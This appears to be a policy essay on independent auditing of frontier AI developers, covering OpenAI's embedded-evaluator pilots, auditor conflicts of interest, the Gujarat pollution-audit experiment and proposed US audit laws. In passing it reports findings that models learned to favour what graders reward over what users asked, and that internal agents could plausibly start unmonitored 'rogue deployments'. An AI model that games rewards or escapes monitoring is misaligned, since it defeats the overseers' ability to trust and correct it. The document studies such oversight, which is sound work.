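Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says the monitoring system was off for a weekend. If the logs are within the agreed access, Apollo can check them and publish what it finds. If they aren't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but gives it the most control over problems that left no written record.

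*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. The staff can read models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning models write out before answering. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access.

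Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report and can compare it with the public version. It is outside management but still belongs to the organisation under review.

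Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, which works against the main reason for embedding evaluators. If it found that an internal model routinely deceived its users while the released models did not, the public report would omit that finding, and the committee would know about it but customers and legislators would not. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

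METR agreed to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Mowshowitz quotes terms under which METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. It can therefore follow up on anything odd it finds, but only within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second test of the monitoring system, which would be a chance to check the repairs made in the summer.

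Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to an audit. Its researchers will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's staff. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, and the work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire is not aiming to tell the public whether OpenAI meets a standard.

### Was it employee-like access?

Before starting work on its pilot, Transluce stated that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Critics thought the same was true of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to them. She also said that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

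OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, replied that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said assessors could ask to speak with other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Developers have reason to guard their secrets, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. But security is a weaker reason for restricting conversation than for monitoring devices and rooms, since an evaluator whom OpenAI already trusts with source code could probably hear an engineer's doubts about a test without adding much risk. Evaluators also can't request a document they don't know exists, and outsiders often learn of documents from an employee's chance remark.

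OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety increased the suspicion. The three later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face breach. After the November announcement he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak knew better than most people what outside investigators need, but as a dismissed employee he is not a neutral witness. The dismissals don't show by themselves that OpenAI wanted to weaken outside scrutiny. However, the evaluators' published terms support his narrower point that OpenAI was offering less than Altman had promised.

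Apollo, one of the evaluators, entered the dispute in early December. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said he was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

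Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) gives more of Chen's reply. He said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He confirmed that this was the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It appears to be the run METR is examining.

That run is a sensible place to begin because, if rewards teach a model that deception works, this will probably happen during reinforcement learning. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as such training progressed, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what users had asked for. Two evaluators examining the same run could also catch each other's mistakes.

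But one training run can't support all four of the claims that OpenAI set for Apollo. At most, it could show that this part of this model's training didn't encourage subversion. To learn whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo needs records of what they did when employees used them, which a training run doesn't contain. Nightingale concluded that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims" and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

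An inconclusive report would still be useful if Apollo explained which missing evidence prevented a conclusion. Apollo's agreement allows this, while the summer pilot's terms were more restrictive. The right to explain what was missing also gives evaluators some bargaining power, because a developer that wants a favourable conclusion has to provide enough evidence for it. That power is small if the developer prefers an inconclusive report to an unfavourable one.

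The dispute matters beyond this pilot because, as Faisal points out, OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that companies can stay safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. That argument is hard to sustain if those organisations say they can't see enough to judge.

By early December, neither Apollo nor OpenAI had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had broken the agreement or Apollo had expected more than the agreement provided. Transluce has promised to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, which would prevent this kind of uncertainty. Apollo and OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty about their own dispute by publishing the same information now, with any sensitive details removed.

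## Who pays and who chooses the auditor

Apollo took a risk by criticising OpenAI in public, because a developer may not invite a critical evaluator back. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In most other industries, the auditor also depends on the company for its fee. Under this arrangement, called auditee-pays, the company chooses, pays and can replace its auditor.

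### Why leniency wins clients

Suppose two auditors start with 20 clients each. The strict one gives 30% of its clients an unfavourable report each year, and the lenient one gives 5%. If half the clients with unfavourable reports switch auditors, the strict auditor will have about 9 of its original clients after five years and the lenient one about 18. The lenient auditor keeps more clients even if neither auditor takes bribes and both sincerely believe their reports.

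An auditor who is tempted to falsify a report has a financial reason to stay honest only if

*d* × *B* < *p* × *S*,

where *d* is the added chance that an honest report loses the client, *B* is the future business at stake, *p* is the chance that somebody detects a false report, and *S* is what the auditor then loses. If an honest report adds a 40% chance of losing $5 million of business, honesty costs $2 million on average. With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million, more than many small firms could pay. A reformer can lower *d* by taking the choice of auditor away from the client, or raise *p* by checking the auditor's work.

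*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence of this pattern from several industries. Car owners, for example, were less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed their vehicle. Makers of AI hiring software have also bought audits on terms that favoured them. Pymetrics helped frame the questions that its auditors would ask. HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results.

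### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest test of a remedy comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit by a firm that they hired and paid. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state could decertify it for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

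Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

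| Change | How it worked | Why it should make auditors more honest |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Each plant had to use the auditor it drew | The plant can't shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss an honest one |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the result | The fee covers real measurements and doesn't depend on pleasing the plant |
| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks | A false reading is more likely to come to light |
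| Pay for accuracy, in the second year | 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the rest | Inaccurate auditors earn less |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and most of their readings fell just below it. When the colleges re-checked plants in this group, 59% of the readings exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

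The new system reduced these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. The improvement was incomplete, because 39% of auditors' particle readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

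About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also had average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than plants under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But the reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how far pollution fell.

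Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

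Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool and the re-checks. The bonus started a year after the other changes, and reported pollution under the new system jumped when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforce one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

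Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that the on-site re-checks had not begun by 2019. Officials read the audit reports themselves instead. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the reason. The re-checks were the part most likely to expose a false report, and the experiment can't show whether the rest works without them.

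### Credit ratings before 2008

The same conflict can do far more damage when many people rely on the same few auditors. Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the seller of a bond usually chose and paid the agency that rated it, and could look elsewhere for a better grade. Agencies gave their highest grades to many US mortgage-backed securities that then lost much of their value. Investors had relied on these grades, and regulators had used them in their rules.

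Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that business interests influenced credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams that assessed complex bundles of debt at one rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. These studies don't show that the way agencies were paid caused the financial crisis, since the agencies also misjudged how many households could default at once.

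In 2008 New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that sellers of securities would have to pay for ratings up front. This made an agency's fee less dependent on the grade it gave, but sellers could still choose the agency. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

The ratings case also weakens a common defence of having auditees pay their auditors, which is that a few prominent auditors will protect their reputations. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a concentrated market, but conclude from recent US history that it isn't enough without oversight. Frontier AI also has only a few prominent evaluators.

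### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to auditee-pays but don't recommend any of them yet, because there is so little evidence on how well they work. Whoever pays or appoints the auditor in the developer's place gains influence over it:

| Who pays | Who would choose the auditor | Who then holds influence | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | Auditors compete to be lenient |
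| All developers, through an industry fund | The fund's managers | The largest contributors, if they control the fund | Standards that suit the industry |
| All developers, through a public levy | A public body | That body, and politicians who can put pressure on it | Political favouritism |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer | Neglect of harm the policy doesn't cover |
| Businesses that use the models | Those businesses, perhaps jointly | The largest customers | Neglect of harm to everyone else |
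| Philanthropists | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors, and the developer through access | Donors' priorities decide what gets examined |
| Taxpayers | A government agency | Ministers and legislators | Budget cuts, or reluctance to criticise a favoured industry |

Brundage and colleagues think having insurers or regulators pay for audits deserves particular attention. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate audit. But an insurer whose policy covers up to $500 million loses no more from a $50 billion disaster than from a $500 million one, so it would have little reason to pay for audits aimed at the worst disasters. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes those risks has no need for an audit of them.

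A public levy comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. A charge of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a developer with sales of $10 billion. That is several times the cost of most audits Brundage and colleagues consider feasible soon. Raji and colleagues also favour a central fund, or having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, similarly wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

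Funding the auditor through a public levy would still leave it exposed to politics, as accounting showed when most of the board of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, was replaced. Fixed terms for the fund's managers and a levy rate set in law would prevent a minister from quickly punishing an auditor for an unwelcome report.

### Evaluators that don't take the money

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach inside OpenAI, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies mainly on philanthropy and also has a small contract from the European AI Office. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), donors gave about $38 million to a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR's work.

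This doesn't make METR independent of developers, because it uses a large amount of free access to their models, which other customers pay for. More importantly, its work depends on information that developers can withhold, so *B* in the honesty condition stands mostly for future access instead of fees. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to protect that access, because developers take part voluntarily and largely set the terms.

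METR needs access from developers but has still published unwelcome conclusions. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the study found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. However, outsiders can't tell what an evaluator has decided to leave out.

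One partial remedy is to give several evaluators the same access, as more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged in a letter in September 2026. A developer that stopped working with one critical evaluator would still face the others. Each evaluator would also have more reason to report a serious problem, since a rival might reveal that it had left the problem out.

Commercial evaluators can have another conflict of interest if they also do other business with the company they evaluate, as Accenture does with Anthropic. There is no public evidence that this has affected Accenture's work, but research in other industries gives reason for concern. According to Raji and colleagues, private emissions testing stations with more chances to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Consultants recommended higher pay for chief executives whose companies also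 bought other services from them. One study of company takeovers found no such effect on independent experts' reports, so the bias isn't universal. Still, if an evaluator earns $1 million from an audit and $20 million from other work for the same developer, a harsh report could put all $21 million at risk. Banning evaluators from selling other services to the developers they audit would remove most of that risk while still allowing commercial firms to do audits.

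Auditors' staff who hope to join a developer, or have just left one, face the same conflicts of interest as peer reviewers, even if their employer takes no money from developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. As in peer review, these would make recruitment harder, and METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has pointed out that METR already competes with developers for staff. A narrower rule would bar people from auditing a recent employer and make them withdraw from an audit as soon as they discuss a job with the developer they are auditing. This would be less burdensome, but it wouldn't affect someone who hopes for an offer and hasn't yet discussed one.

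### Can AI auditors be assigned at random?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all certified to do much the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, and their organisations specialise in different areas, so a simple lottery could assign SecureBio's biologists to test models for deception.

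A lottery could instead draw a lead auditor from one list and specialists from others, but the lists would be short. If five organisations could lead an audit and two had a conflict of interest with the developer, the developer would know that its auditor would be one of the other three. It could then cultivate good relations with all of them, and they would expect to audit the same developer again within a few years.

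Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer probably matters more than making it random. A public body that appointed the auditor would also prevent a developer from choosing a lenient one or dismissing a critical one. A lottery adds protection against favouritism by the public body itself. With so few candidates, the body could provide some of that protection by publishing its reasons for each appointment.

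The appointment should last longer than a year, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits. But an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. A single term of perhaps three years, with no renewal, would be a reasonable compromise, because the evaluator would have time to learn how the company works but couldn't win another term by pleasing it.

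Re-checks need fewer organisations than a lottery does. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings never audited the same plants, so they had no clients there to lose. A government testing body could do the re-checks for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. If it repeated a random 20% of an evaluator's tests and log checks, and five of the original results were false, it would have about a 67% chance of repeating at least one of them. Judgements about a company's governance would be much harder to re-check than a pollution reading, and paying a bonus for their accuracy would make little sense.

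Assigning auditors would not work if a developer could decline the one it received and wait for a friendlier one. Gujarat's plants risked closure if they submitted no audit, but about 30% of those in the experiment submitted none in a typical year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, the most polluting plants were the most likely not to submit one.

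## Licensed private auditors and mandatory audits

A developer that is legally required to undergo an audit may still be free to choose the auditor. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September, and a bill in Congress would have the federal government license private organisations to examine the largest developers.

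### Regulatory markets

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In a regulatory market, a government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, instead of writing detailed rules and sending its own inspectors as it would under ordinary regulation. Every developer must pay for oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. A regulator whose clients don't achieve the outcomes can lose its licence.

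For example, a government might require that no model give a novice real help with a biological weapon. One private regulator might hire biologists to try to get past a model's filters, while another might look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. The one with the cheaper or more reliable method should win clients, and it could change that method without waiting for new legislation.

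The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version of this idea, calling the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from corporations. Private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's scheme could penalise their clients, but Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that IVOs lack this power and could punish a client only by giving up the client's fees.

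The threat of losing a licence works only if the government can tell good auditors from bad ones. That is hard when the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. Suppose each client of a careful IVO has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each client of a careless IVO has a 2% chance. If both have two clients, the careful IVO has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one about 67%. A government that judged them only by disasters would probably see no difference, so it also has to check their work.

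### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and create two separate checks.

The first applies to "large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows the framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but not a licence.

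"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, estimates that roughly five companies meet these thresholds. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. Homewood and colleagues considered this kind of review harder than a compliance review.

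Under the bill's unusual definition of "good enough", a developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model should bring $500 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $50 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 0.5%, which makes the expected loss $250 billion, but fails if the chance is 2%, which makes it $1 trillion. Competent experts could easily disagree that much about the probability, and a developer that chooses its own IVO could look for an optimistic one.

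### One developer under the bill

The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If the next Congress enacted an identical bill on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late August to write the licensing rules. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering their tests, their staff and how they would check repairs.

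If the first IVO with room for clients received its licence on 1 January 2028, a very large developer would have until 1 January 2029 to hire one. At the recent rate of one major model every 110 days, about six could appear between the law's enactment and that deadline.

The IVO could ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models that the developer uses only internally. Suppose it discovers that a research team is running an unreleased model on machines that the monitoring system doesn't cover. The bill sets a timetable for what follows:

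| Time after the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department simultaneously |
| By day 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations |
| Within 7 days of that reply | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough |
| By day 30 | The developer sends Commerce its own account, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |
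| Within 6 months | The IVO reports again, or sooner if it learns that an earlier conclusion no longer holds |

The bill gives an IVO less power than CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* suggests. The article reports that an IVO would have to determine that a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough. The bill's fines for this part of the process, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to a developer that doesn't hire an IVO, denies it access or fails to report. They don't directly apply to a developer that reports on time that it will ignore the IVO's advice. Commerce's regulations would have to specify when a developer must make a repair.

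An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development or use.

If the IVO had approved the developer's safeguards and they proved inadequate, Commerce would have to revoke the IVO's licence, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to put warnings in writing. It may also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness, since a long list protects the licence even if it makes the most serious problem easy to miss.

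### Illinois and California

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. The law requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer can pass the audit with a weak framework.

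The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, also bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict the notes they take. State officials receive only a redacted report, even if they ask for more. If a federal law imposed equivalent audits and incident reporting, Illinois could accept compliance with that law instead.

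The fine for skipping an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so a first fine could cost less than the audit. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, though bad publicity adds to the penalty.

California's laws regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of SB 813 that would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. The version that became law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), dropped that protection. Courts may treat an audit that follows the state's standards as relevant evidence, but the audit doesn't settle a case. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide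 how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization (IVO).

The companion law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone selling audits of AI systems' compliance with California law to join a public register from 2029. Registered auditors can't review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the auditee in the previous 12 months. Accountants can meet these requirements by following their profession's own rules. Legislators dropped an earlier ban on auditors joining the auditee within a year after an audit, so an auditor could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

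| | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Auditors that seek designation as IVOs | Anyone selling audits of compliance with state law |
| Who audits | A qualified third party, without a licence | A federally licensed IVO | A qualified third party, without a licence | An IVO, if a company chooses to hire one | A registered auditor |
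| Against what | The developer's own framework | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The law, including the developer's framework | Methods the IVO proposes when it applies | State law, using recognised standards where they exist |
| Who sees the report | The public, after redactions; Commerce also gets an unredacted copy | Commerce in full; the public after redactions | The public and state officials, after redactions | No rule on publishing audits; IVOs report yearly on their own methods | The auditee |
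| Penalty or legal benefit | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same for developers; IVOs are immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | An audit can count as evidence in court | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| Start | A year after enactment | A year after Commerce licenses the first IVO with capacity | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Rules due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
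| Status | Went to House committees in July 2026 | The same | Law since July 2026 | Law since September 2026 | Law since September 2026 |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee in September, when Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote.

Neither California law specifies how deep an audit must go, so a registered auditor could sell a superficial review as an audit. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should define an adequate AI audit and whether it should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers.

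### The case for private auditors

Legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them do, and a technical rule written into law may be out of date before it takes effect. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, therefore praises the FRONTIER Act for relying on licensed organisations to judge developers' safeguards instead of setting detailed technical standards. Dean Ball, another supporter of private governance, compares the arrangement to bank supervision.

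Fathom also argues that the science of measuring AI risk is far behind what serious oversight requires. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner, a Fathom staff member writes that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. Steady demand for audits could pay for better tests, as long as clients reward them over easier ones.

Some developers support mandatory audits too. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits in September, although the company hasn't endorsed the whole bill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also proposed terms for an AI law. Their support makes a law more likely to pass, but it is weak evidence that the audits would be strict, since a developer may also prefer choosing its own auditor to being assigned an inspector.

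### Speed, leniency and who hires the referee

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, argues that IVOs would compete to meet the government's minimum standard as quickly and cheaply as possible. Credit-rating agencies did much the same before 2008, despite government certification. Customers wouldn't necessarily push for stricter audits. A house buyer wants a strict fire inspection because they could lose the house, but the buyer of an AI service bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe and may prefer a developer whose lenient IVO lets it add features sooner.

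Scholl also doubts that governments would punish failing auditors severely enough. He cites the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, who were fined $745,000. Governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The same problem could arise sooner in AI. If three IVOs served five developers, closing one would shift its work to the other two, and Commerce might tolerate a mediocre IVO rather than leave a developer without any.

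The FRONTIER Act gives supporters a partial answer to Scholl. Because Commerce receives each IVO's report directly, a developer can't keep an unwelcome one from the government, whereas a rating agency's client could quietly take its business elsewhere. Commerce can also order another assessment at any time to check the findings.

The bill also shields IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so the licence is most of what a lenient IVO can lose. Suppose the licence is worth $50 million, and an honest report adds a 30% chance of losing a client worth $20 million. The honest report then costs the IVO $6 million on average. If only a disaster would expose a false report, and the chance of one is 1%, a false report costs $500,000 on average. That would rise to $10 million if Commerce had others repeat a fifth of the IVO's work and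 the IVO lost its licence whenever they found a false report. The power to order repeat assessments may therefore matter more than the licence itself, and the bill lets officials decide how often to use it.

Assigning IVOs to developers at random would reduce the pressure to please clients, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve IVOs' methods. That is a serious problem for a pure market, but IVOs could compete on accuracy rather than for developers' favour. Commerce could give more assignments to IVOs whose findings held up when others repeated their work, much as Gujarat paid accurate auditors more. It would need enough repeated assessments to compare IVOs fairly.

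*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), similarly objects that under the main proposals, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that anyone who underestimated a risk could lose their own money. It raises the same objection to a pilot in Connecticut, where the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations. Their certification would help companies in court but not fully protect them.

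Supporters of IVOs can reply that an insurer has little reason to look for disasters far beyond its policy limit, while an IVO could have a legal duty to do so. But an insurer at least pays for some of its mistakes, and the FRONTIER Act protects IVOs from most claims. Congress could make IVOs pay for some mistakes too by requiring each one to put down a deposit, which it would forfeit if a repeat assessment exposed a negligent finding. The deposit would have to be small enough for specialist nonprofits to afford, or only large consulting firms would apply.

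A mandatory audit can also change how staff behave. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Staff will probably be less candid with an IVO that sends its report straight to the government than with a confidential reviewer, so the case for IVOs is strongest when they check facts that leave a record.

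### Delegated certification at Boeing

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long let aircraft makers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. The companies pay these employees, and the FAA supervises them. The FAA relies on this system because it has too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft itself.

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. It took readings from only one sensor at a time. Boeing later gave the software more power to move the tail, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. False sensor readings set off the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

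Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, which stayed out of service in the United States for about 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how strongly the software could act. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and bars their managers from interfering with that work. The FAA also may not delegate approval of certain critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The FAA still delegates certification work, but it has taken back some of the most important decisions.

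An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's reviewers because its staff wouldn't work for the developer. But overseeing IVOs would be harder than overseeing Boeing. The FAA lost track of an important change despite having certified aircraft for decades, and the Commerce Department would be supervising IVOs through a new office. If the office's staff can't judge an IVO's methods, they will have to accept the IVO's conclusions, much as the FAA accepted Boeing's.

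Boeing's late change to MCAS is also a warning about software that developers can alter within hours. Suppose an IVO approves the safeguards around a coding agent, and a month later the developer lets the agent change its own test environment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO must issue a new report within seven days of concluding that its earlier finding no longer holds. But the bill's provisions on IVO access have developers provide information when an IVO asks for it. An IVO that doesn't know of a change won't ask about it, so the regulations should require developers to report changes to an agent's permissions without being asked.

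### Who audits the auditors

Someone has to write the standards that auditors follow, decide who is competent to apply them and check completed audits. The bills and laws of 2026 give these jobs mainly to existing government departments. In 2024, Manheim and colleagues proposed a dedicated AI Audit Standards Board. They argued that publishing more standards could do harm if the standards contradicted one another, went out of date or had no effect on what companies did. A permanent board would revise audit methods as the technology changed, drawing on practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and accounting.

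Suppose two auditors conclude that developers monitor all internal use of their models, but one checked 60 sessions and the other read a policy. A standards board could set a minimum number of sessions to check and require auditors to compare the monitoring logs with records of computing use. The board could revise the method without new legislation when developers start running thousands of agents at once.

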